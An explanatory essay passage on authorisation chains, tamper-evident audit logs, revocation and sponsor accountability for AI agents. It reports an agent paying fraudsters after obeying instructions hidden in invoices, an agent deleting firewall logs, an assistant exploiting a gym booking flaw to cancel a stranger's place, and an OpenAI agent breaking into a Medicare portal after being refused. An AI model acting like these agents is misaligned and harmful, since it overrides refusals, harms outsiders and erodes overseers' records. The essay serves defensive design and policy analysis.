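When agents share helpers, the record of who authorised whom looks less like a chain than like a network of branching and merging paths. Suppose the payment agent serves two routes:

- clerk → purchasing agent → payment agent
- finance director → payroll agent → payment agent

The company discovers that the purchasing agent has been following instructions hidden in invoices and wants to cut it off. Disabling the payment agent would stop the fraud but also everyone's wages. Disabling only the purchasing agent's login might leave the payment agent with work the purchasing agent has already sent.

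VERA, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, treats each handover as an edge in a delegation graph, or an arrow in a diagram like the one above. Revoking one arrow doesn't end an agent's access as long as at least one independent path of valid authorisations still reaches it. If the company revokes the arrow from the purchasing agent to the payment agent, the payment agent remains available for payroll through the finance director.

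If a second clerk also reached the payment agent through the purchasing agent, her path would not be independent of the first. It would use the same revoked arrow and fail too. Counting the users who had authorised payments would give the wrong answer, because two users can depend on the same compromised agent.

The payment agent should keep running for payroll, but it could then wrongly pay the invoice. Its remaining authority comes from the finance director, who never authorised the £4,200. If the payment system checks only whether the agent has some valid path of authority, the agent can use authority meant for wages to finish the clerk's payment, which would make it a confused deputy. Each request therefore has to include the specific path it relies on.

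Revocation also has to cover work in progress. Zhou and Zhang warn that a delegated agent can keep working after the agent that started it has changed its plan, and that a stored result can remain available after access to its source has ended. Removing a delegation link doesn't delete a price list that a sub-agent has already copied. The company has to stop the running sub-agents, find out what information they hold and check for scheduled payments.

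### What the audit record should hold

A useful record lets the auditor reconstruct the decision as well as the payment. Besides the facts that the policy decision point checked, it should name the sponsors and give the rule applied and the outcome. The entry for the £4,200 payment could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and transaction number | 10:04, transaction 88213 |
| Action, with its exact details | Pay £4,200 to the account on file for supplier 208 |
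| Delegating user | Clerk 17 |
| Agents, in order, with their sessions | Purchasing agent, session 614; payment agent, session 92 |
| Sponsors at that moment | Head of purchasing; finance director |
| Grant and its limits | One payment, at most £4,200, expires 10:10 |
| Decision and the rule behind it | Allowed under version 12 of the payment rules |
| Source of the account number | Supplier register |
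| Result | Bank accepted the transfer |

The record should also include refused requests. If a payment agent was refused £40,000 three times before it requested £4,200, those refusals are important to an auditor, but a log of successful payments would omit them.

The source of the account number is easy to leave out of the log, but it may be the most useful item in a fraud investigation. If the number came from the invoice, the auditor knows to examine the invoice. The log can store a hash of the invoice instead of the whole file, which may contain private information. The auditor can later use the hash to check that the archived invoice is the one the agent read.

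The agent's explanation deserves less weight. In NIST's concept paper of February 2026, Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log both their actions and their intent. But a logged reason has the same weakness as a declared purpose, because the agent that writes it may have been misled.

### Protecting the record from changes

An agent that can edit its own log can delete the evidence of what it did, even if no one told it to. The Australian guidance describes an agent that deleted firewall logs during a clean-up, without malicious intent. The enforcement point should therefore write the log, and the agents should have no permission to change it.

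Administrators can still change it, so many systems link the entries with hashes. If r<sub>n</sub> is the newest entry, the log stores

h<sub>n</sub> = H(h<sub>n−1</sub>, r<sub>n</sub>),

where H is a hash function and h<sub>n−1</sub> is the hash stored with the previous entry. If somebody changes the payee in entry 50, the hash of entry 50 no longer matches, and neither does any later one. This makes the log tamper-evident. It doesn't make it tamper-proof, because an administrator who controls the whole log can change entry 50 and recalculate every hash after it.

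To prevent that, the company can send the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour. The administrator could then rewrite only the entries made since the last hash was sent. An outside copy still can't reveal an event that nobody logged. The best way to find missing entries is to compare the log with records that someone else keeps, such as the bank's statement. A payment on the statement without a matching entry means the money went out by a route the log doesn't cover.

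Non-repudiation means having evidence strong enough that a person can't credibly deny having done something. A log entry that reads "clerk approved" is only the company's account of what the clerk did. A signature from a key on her own phone is much stronger evidence, because the company couldn't have made it without her device. NIST adds that people who approve requests out of habit undermine the non-repudiation their approval was supposed to provide. The clerk might admit that she touched the fingerprint reader but argue that nobody could have expected her to read her ninetieth request of the day.

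### Where the trail breaks

Traces most often fail where accounts are shared. Many people run an agent on their own computer under their own user account, which NIST says lets the agent impersonate them. The log then records the agent's commands as theirs. A similar problem further along the chain is harder to notice. An agent may identify itself properly to a tool server, which then makes its own request to a service such as Salesforce or GitHub. South reports that the Model Context Protocol had not fully standardised this last step and that servers often relied on custom solutions. If the tool server uses one account for all its users, Salesforce's log will identify only the tool server. That log can be matched with the tool server's own log only if both contain the same transaction number.

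Agents that operate a web browser also make actions harder to trace. They click the same buttons as a person and bypass the controls that apply to programs, so a website may detect only a logged-in customer.

The `sub` field can name only one person, but an agent may take instructions from several. In a team's chat channel, one clerk might ask a purchasing agent to pay an invoice, a colleague might correct the amount and a third might tell it to hurry. South found no popular protocol for agents that serve several people with different permissions in one conversation. Until there is one, the company could require one named person to confirm each payment, and could keep the conversation as supporting evidence. The confirming clerk's spending limit should apply even if a more senior colleague took part in the chat.

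An identifier such as "Clerk-17" is meaningful only inside the organisation that issued it. A supplier can't look the clerk up and may have no right to know her name. The supplier's agent may also pass the order to a warehouse agent and a delivery firm that the purchasing company can't see. Realistically, each company can keep its own part of the trail and exchange transaction numbers and signed statements, so that an investigator can join the parts later. This works only if both companies keep their records long enough and agree to open them.

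Each company also has to trust how the other runs its systems. In a comment under NIST's August post, a representative of the security company Hushmesh argued that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation that operates it, including its administrators and its handling of keys. The representative added that these dependencies accumulate when agents from several organisations work together. Hushmesh sells an alternative, but the point is right. A supplier that accepts the purchasing company's signature also trusts everyone who could misuse the signing key not to do so.

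Scheduled tasks have the opposite problem, because no user is present. Suppose the clerk sets up a monthly payment in March and leaves the company in June, and the agent makes the payment again in September. Putting the clerk in `sub` would suggest that a former employee requested the September payment. It would be accurate to put the agent there instead, but the auditor couldn't trace the payment to a person.

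It seems best to record the agent as acting on its own, along with its sponsor and a reference to the standing instruction that caused it to act. The instruction should show that the clerk created it in March, who has confirmed it since, and when it ends. If an instruction's author has left, the payment system can then refuse to act on it until somebody else takes it over. South notes that one agent may alternate between working independently and working for a user, so the log has to record which it was doing for each action. A fixed setting on the agent's account would be wrong whenever the agent switched.

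### The questions NIST asked

Standards writers have yet to settle much of this. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to handle "on behalf of" delegation, how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when a person must approve something, and how to connect an agent's actions to that person's authorisation so that nobody can deny them later. They also asked whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or last only for a task. The public had until 2 April to reply. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference talk announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

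Some responses propose complete systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human Anchored Intent Bound Delegation for AI Agents* describes HAID, a chain of signed handovers. Each handover can only narrow the permissions, and each can be traced back to a person's pseudonym. The foundation says this approach has resisted prompt injection almost perfectly in standard tests, because injected text cannot change what the agent is allowed to do. The approach may well stop an injected instruction to send money to a stranger, but not a payment to a false account number that the clerk has already signed.

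NIST's cyber-security centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the comments and reviews new ones as they arrive, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US federal agencies have had to use for AI since September 2026. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) covers a related NIST request about agent security. It reports wide agreement that existing security principles still apply but need adapting.

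The fullest answer so far is Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a set of ten principles that NIST published on 27 October. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have an identity separate from the people and systems it works for. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident log that it can't alter. NIST accepts that current standards and products don't meet all ten principles, and it plans to build example systems and publish a practical guide.

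According to Biometric Update, the principles also make every agent traceable to "whoever launched it". For the purchasing agent, that could be the clerk who gave it the invoice, the developer who switched it on or the company that runs it. The payment agent started work on this invoice after a request from another agent.

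## Does naming a sponsor make anyone answerable for harm?

Suppose the £4,200 went to a fraudster. The auditor's complete record shows that the clerk asked for the payment and the purchasing agent passed the job to the payment agent, and it lists each agent's sponsor. But a list of sponsors doesn't pay the supplier or give the board the explanation it wants.

Linking an agent to a sponsor could provide attribution, answerability or liability, and people often talk as if one implied the others. Attribution means knowing which agent acted and whose it was. Answerability means that a particular person has to explain what happened and put it right. Liability means that somebody has to pay or face punishment.

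Identity systems and logs mainly provide attribution. They can show that the head of purchasing was the purchasing agent's sponsor at 10:04. Her job and the company's rules determine whether she has to explain the payment, and the law determines whether anyone has to compensate the supplier. A company could name a sponsor for every agent it runs and still have no procedure for questioning sponsors.

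Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a human, limited to what that human delegated, and open to being contested afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. The ability to contest an action comes closest to answerability, but they describe it as being for the user who delegated the task or the people whose data the agent handles. The unpaid supplier is neither, and the people an agent harms are often outsiders like the supplier.

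### Who pays under agency and employment law

In law, an agent is a person who acts for another person or a company, called the principal, with the principal's consent and under its control. If a company's buyer signs a contract within her authority, the company has to honour it. It may have to do so even if she exceeded her instructions, if it gave the supplier reason to think she had the authority. Employment law adds vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

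Under both rules the company pays, not the employee's manager. The head of purchasing isn't liable for a clerk's mistake just because she supervises the clerk, since both work for the company. An agent's sponsor is in much the same position as that manager, so these rules give little reason to expect a sponsor to pay for what the agent does.

Agency law fits software awkwardly because a legal agent has to be a person who can agree to act for someone else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt finds agency law useful for identifying what can go wrong, because human and AI agents can both know things their principals don't, use their own discretion and pass work to others. He is more doubtful about the incentives,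 monitoring and punishment that employers use to control human agents, which may not work on software that makes hard-to-interpret decisions at great speed and on a large scale.

An employee's motive can decide whether the employer is liable for harm the employee causes. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an internal auditor who had leaked its payroll data, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta, not the company's business. Tomašev and colleagues observe that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although a badly specified goal can lead them to act against their users' wishes. If a court applied the employment rules by analogy, a company would probably be liable when its agent pursued a task too aggressively and paid the wrong supplier, because the agent was still doing the company's business. The outcome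 is less certain when an agent follows an instruction hidden in an invoice, because it is then doing the fraudster's business. A court would more likely ask whether the company took reasonable care with its software.

Courts and tribunals can make a company pay for harm its AI agent causes without a new theory of agents. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, without finding out which employee was in charge of the chatbot. The claim was small, and the decision doesn't bind other courts.

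A sponsor can still be liable for her own conduct. If the head of purchasing deliberately set up an agent to defraud suppliers, she couldn't avoid liability by saying she acted for the company. If she was only careless, it would be harder to hold her liable, because the supplier would have to show that she personally owed it a duty of care. The supplier would normally sue the company anyway, since the company has more money. The sponsor record could be evidence of who was supposed to be watching the agent, but it doesn't create a duty to compensate anyone.

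### Article 26 and Singapore's framework

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to a legal requirement for sponsors. It applies to deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system professionally under their own authority. A deployer of a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

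A company breaches this duty if the employee it names doesn't understand the system or can't override it. The employee is not in breach. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The person overseeing the system does not become liable by accepting the job. A self-employed recruiter who used a high-risk system to rank applicants could be fined personally, but only because she would be the deployer.

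Article 26 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that came into force in July moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. So no company has to comply yet. Many agents will never fall under the article. For example, an agent that pays suppliers' invoices is probably outside the high-risk list.

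Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework, which applies to agents in general, advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep humans meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. It recommends dividing duties among senior managers, product teams, security staff and users, setting outside suppliers' duties by contract, and deciding in advance when an agent needs a person's approval. It also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well so far.

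Singapore's framework spreads responsibility across several jobs, which seems more realistic than giving all of it to one sponsor. It has no penalties of its own and leaves legal responsibility with the organisation. Neither the framework nor Article 26 makes an individual sponsor liable for an agent's actions.

### The case for a named person

If the sponsor doesn't pay for the harm, naming one has to serve some other purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* tells large organisations, as the first of its immediate actions, to appoint a named executive who is accountable both for attackers' use of AI and for the organisation's own.

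The practical argument for naming a sponsor is that shared duties often go undone, a problem that remains when the sponsor is a group. If an agent starts paying the wrong people late at night, the company can phone one named person. Because she will have to explain any such failure, she also has a reason to ask awkward questions before the agent goes live, such as why it needs access to the payroll.

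Long chains of agents strengthen this argument. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. A model tends to comply with any request that doesn't trigger its safety rules, so a slightly wrong request could pass through three such agents without any of them questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice ambiguous requests and either challenge them or ask a human to check, and the second option requires a human for the agent to ask.

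Legislators can also attach personal liability to a named role. British banks have had to assign defined responsibilities to named senior managers since 2016, and regulators can fine a manager who fails to take reasonable steps. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and the move went badly wrong. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the new system's supplier properly.

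The Abarca case is probably the best model for sponsorship that carries real consequences, but it depends on features that an ordinary sponsor record lacks. A statute created the duty, the regulator had to show what Abarca himself had failed to do, and he held a senior post with matching control. The bank also paid nearly 600 times as much as he did, so it could not use him to avoid punishment.

### The moral crumple zone

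A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the people inside don't take the full force. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applies the idea to automated systems. She argues that a human who had limited control over the system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and the people who built it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but this showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Early accounts laid much of the blame on the operators, who did make mistakes, but did so while relying on misleading instruments.

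The 2018 crash that killed Elaine Herzberg is a closer parallel to the position of an AI agent's sponsor. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her as she crossed a road in Arizona at night. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. Investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had not supervised its drivers properly.

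Investigators found that Vasquez had spent much of the journey looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But her job was to watch a machine that nearly always drove correctly, and people are bad at that. She was the one convicted of a crime, although Uber chose the job, the car's software and the level of supervision.

A sponsor could easily take the blame for weak controls that the company chose. For example, a company might save money by giving an agent broad access and few controls, and the agent might then pay a fraudster. The investigation finds that the head of purchasing renewed the agent's access in June. If she takes the blame, the company has little reason to improve the controls. Sponsors who expect blame may also hide near misses, or protect themselves by demanding approval for every trivial step, which produces so many prompts that people stop reading them.

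### Twenty thousand actions a day

How much a sponsor can control is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose one sponsor is responsible for 400 agents, each of which takes 50 consequential actions a day, such as a payment or a change to a customer's record. Checking one action takes 30 seconds. The daily review would then need

400 × 50 × 30 = 600,000 seconds,

or about 167 hours. That is the full working day of 21 people, each working eight hours without a break. Thirty seconds is also optimistic for an invoice, because the reviewer has to open it and compare it with an order.

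A sponsor who can spare an hour a day can check 120 of the 20,000 actions, or 0.6 per cent. Checking all of one agent's actions takes 25 minutes a day, so a sponsor could check two agents in an hour, or 19 in a full working day.

Tomašev and colleagues discuss this as span of control, the management term for how many workers one manager can handle. They consider it crucial to establish how many agents a human can reliably oversee without tiring too much or making too many errors. That number depends on the task, and critical work justifies more expensive oversight. A sponsor's limit should therefore depend less on the number of agents than on how many consequential actions they take and how long each action takes to check.

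Checking a random sample of actions helps with some faults. Suppose agents take 20,000 actions a day and one in a thousand is harmful. A sample of 120 each day has about an 11 per cent chance of including at least one harmful action. Over 20 working days the chance rises to about 91 per cent, so the sponsor would probably learn within a month that something was wrong, but the agents would have taken 400 harmful actions in those 20 days.

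This also assumes that the sponsor recognises a harmful action when she sees it. In the test of Claude Code's permission prompts, people stopped only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. At that rate, the chance of catching at least one harmful action in a month falls from 91 to about 28 per cent. The true chance could well be higher, because payments may be easier to judge than commands, and a sponsor calmly reviewing a sample may do better than a programmer in a hurry.

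Sorting actions by risk works better. If rules handle the routine payments and send the sponsor only the riskiest 1 per cent, she gets 200 a day, which take 100 minutes to review at 30 seconds each. At a more careful five minutes each, they would take almost 17 hours, so the company would need slightly more than two full-time reviewers.

### When it is fair to blame a sponsor

It is unfair to blame somebody for harm she had no real chance to prevent. An agent's sponsor has a real chance only if she has knowledge, time, and the power to stop the agent and to refuse the role.

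Knowledge means that the sponsor knew of the danger or would have known if she had done her job. She has to understand what the agent can do, what it can access and how it has failed before. A head of purchasing who has never heard of prompt injection can't foresee that the agent might follow instructions written in an invoice. But a sponsor who chose to ignore the alerts can't plead ignorance.

The sponsor of 400 agents doesn't have time to check every payment, so it would be unfair to blame her for missing one bad payment among 20,000. She could still deserve some blame for accepting 400 agents without protest, or for telling the board that she had reviewed them all.

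The power to stop an agent is useful only if the sponsor can use it before the harm is done. In Microsoft's Entra, a sponsor can disable an agent, which ends a run of bad payments but doesn't prevent the first one. Preventing the first requires control over the agent's settings, which Entra gives to the owner. If the IT department owns the agent and refuses the sponsor's request for a lower payment limit, the department should take the blame for the next large loss.

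The power to refuse makes the other conditions possible, because a sponsor can then insist on training, fewer agents or tighter limits before she accepts. She loses that bargaining power if her company automatically makes her the sponsor when a colleague leaves. Employees do answer for most of their duties without being able to refuse them, but a manager who inherits a team at least knows that she has it. A sponsor assigned automatically may not know that she has an agent. A reasonable minimum would be that nobody becomes a sponsor until she has accepted, and that an agent nobody accepts is switched off.

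These conditions don't all have to be met in full. A sponsor who had little time but plenty of warning may deserve part of the blame, and the rest belongs to whoever decided how much time she had. Article 26 similarly makes the company responsible for giving its overseers competence, authority and support.

### The gym's waiting list

A user's AI assistant removed another customer from an Australian gym's waiting list. The case is a useful test because it was clear who was behind the assistant. The user, identified in reports only as Andrew, works for a company that sells AI products. He was trying out OpenClaw, a free program that lets a model carry out tasks by itself, with Anthropic's Claude as the model, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*. He was the assistant's delegating user, sponsor, owner and deployer.

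Reports differ on what he asked for. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked the assistant to move him up the waiting list. IBTimes UK reports that he was fourth in the queue and asked whether he could move up. If he only asked a question, he had not authorised any change to the list.

The assistant discovered that the booking system would let any customer cancel anyone's reservation. It "tested" this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes the assistant's message telling Andrew that he had moved from fourth to third. IBTimes UK reports that he took first place, but the message contradicts that.

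A verified sponsor link would have told the gym whom to contact. It would not have saved the other customer's place, because the booking system didn't check whether the person cancelling was the person who had booked, and it would not have checked a sponsor's name either. The fix was an ordinary authorisation check. Andrew acted responsibly afterwards by having the assistant write to the gym's software supplier to describe the flaw, even though nobody had registered him as a sponsor.

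The customer who was removed from the queue got much less. IBTimes UK found no sign that anyone had told them what had happened, and if they had rejoined, they would have started at the back. Answering for the harm would have meant apologising to the customer and restoring their place. The gym could have done both if it had kept a record of the original list and had a rule about telling people what had happened.

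IBTimes UK cites three offences in Australia's Criminal Code. Unauthorised changes that impair data carry up to ten years in prison. Each offence requires proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew had asked for a gym class. No one had reported any charges when the article appeared, and later coverage doesn't mention any official finding.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a civil dispute over cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known from the time he wrote the trading program until it made the trades. This approach works for a program that follows its author's fixed rules, but it works badly for an agent that finds a flaw its user has never heard of. A sponsor link would identify Andrew even more firmly, but it would not change what he knew.

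Engadget doubts that Andrew could have been much more careful, since nobody thinks to add "without hacking anything" to a request for a gym class. That is a good defence of his first request. But before he mentioned the waiting list, the assistant had told him that it had booked classes months beyond the gym's limit. By then he had a warning, time to think about a single booking and the power to switch the assistant off, and nobody had made him use the assistant in the first place. Some blame seems fair, in proportion to the harm, which was one lost place in a queue.

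The Australian Signals Directorate responded by recommending that a human review and approve what agents do, particularly where their actions may affect outside services or other users. In this case, that would have taken almost no effort, because most people would understand the prompt "Cancel another member's place?" and refuse it.

### The Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, OpenAI was the responsible organisation, and the people affected didn't hear from it for almost three months. The portal publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and researchers use it to look up totals rather than individual patients. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

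An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it turned to the Medicare portal. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public search page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the incident to 18 June, the date in the United States at the time.

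According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests and that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The agent bypassed the portal's access controls, so no grant or token limited what it could do. The portal never checked the agent's identity, so it could not check for a sponsor either.

The delays before anyone in government could act were as follows:

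| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opens non-public files | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia notices the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw | 15 September | 88 |

A sponsor would probably not have shortened the first 54 days. OpenAI found the incident in a review of what it called "billions" of evaluation and training runs. Reviewing one billion runs at 30 seconds each would take one person more than 4,000 working years. A named sponsor could not fairly be blamed for missing this run. Software might have caught it sooner, for instance by raising an alert when an agent sends commands to a government server.

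Signed web requests could have helped with attribution during this period by showing in the portal's logs whose agent it was, but only if someone had checked the logs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach.

By the tests of knowledge, time and power, blaming a person would be easiest to justify for the delay over the next 29 days. By 12 August people at OpenAI knew what the agent had done, and they could have warned the Australian government in an afternoon. A sponsor with a clear duty to notify the victim within, say, three days could have made a real difference. It's less clear that the sponsor is the right person to blame, since a senior executive or a lawyer would normally decide whether to tell a foreign government about a breach.

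The warning went by email to an address for security tips from the public at 2.42 in the morning, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. Attribution was complete by then because OpenAI had named itself, but neither side had a contact whose job was to call the other.

OpenAI's senior leaders answered for the harm later. The company apologised publicly on 29 September, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded its initial responses "fell short". Kwon had to reply to the inquiry's questions, but the pressure to answer came from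 the inquiry and the publicity. The name in any sponsor field played no visible part.

Nobody has yet faced liability. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary compiled with the help of AI, reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also states that OpenAI broke no existing law, which remains unconfirmed. When reporters asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had broken no existing law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

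The government's review of the incident made 18 recommendations, which the government accepted in November without publishing the findings behind them. It plans a new AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, including on companies that don't report incidents quickly. The legislation is due in Parliament in 2027. The review also recommended exploring protections for AI developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses, which could make people less inclined to stay quiet for fear of personal blame.

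Another recommendation is that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that a particular person knew what the software was doing, which was the obstacle to charges in the gym case. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Britain has had a "failure to prevent" offence for corporate bribery since 2011.

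The proposed offence would apply to the company, not to an individual sponsor. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, would go further and make the people in charge of AI companies criminally liable. According to Bot Mutiny, he argues that these companies are so wealthy that it is almost impossible to fine them enough. He may be right about fines, but the people in charge decide how much to spend on safeguards and whether an agent without them may use the internet, while the sponsor of one research agent may have made neither decision.

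An offence of this kind would give companies a new reason to name sponsors, because a neat list of responsible employees looks like a reasonable step. A court should ask how many agents each sponsor was responsible for, how long they spent on reviews, and whether any of them had ever managed to stop an agent.
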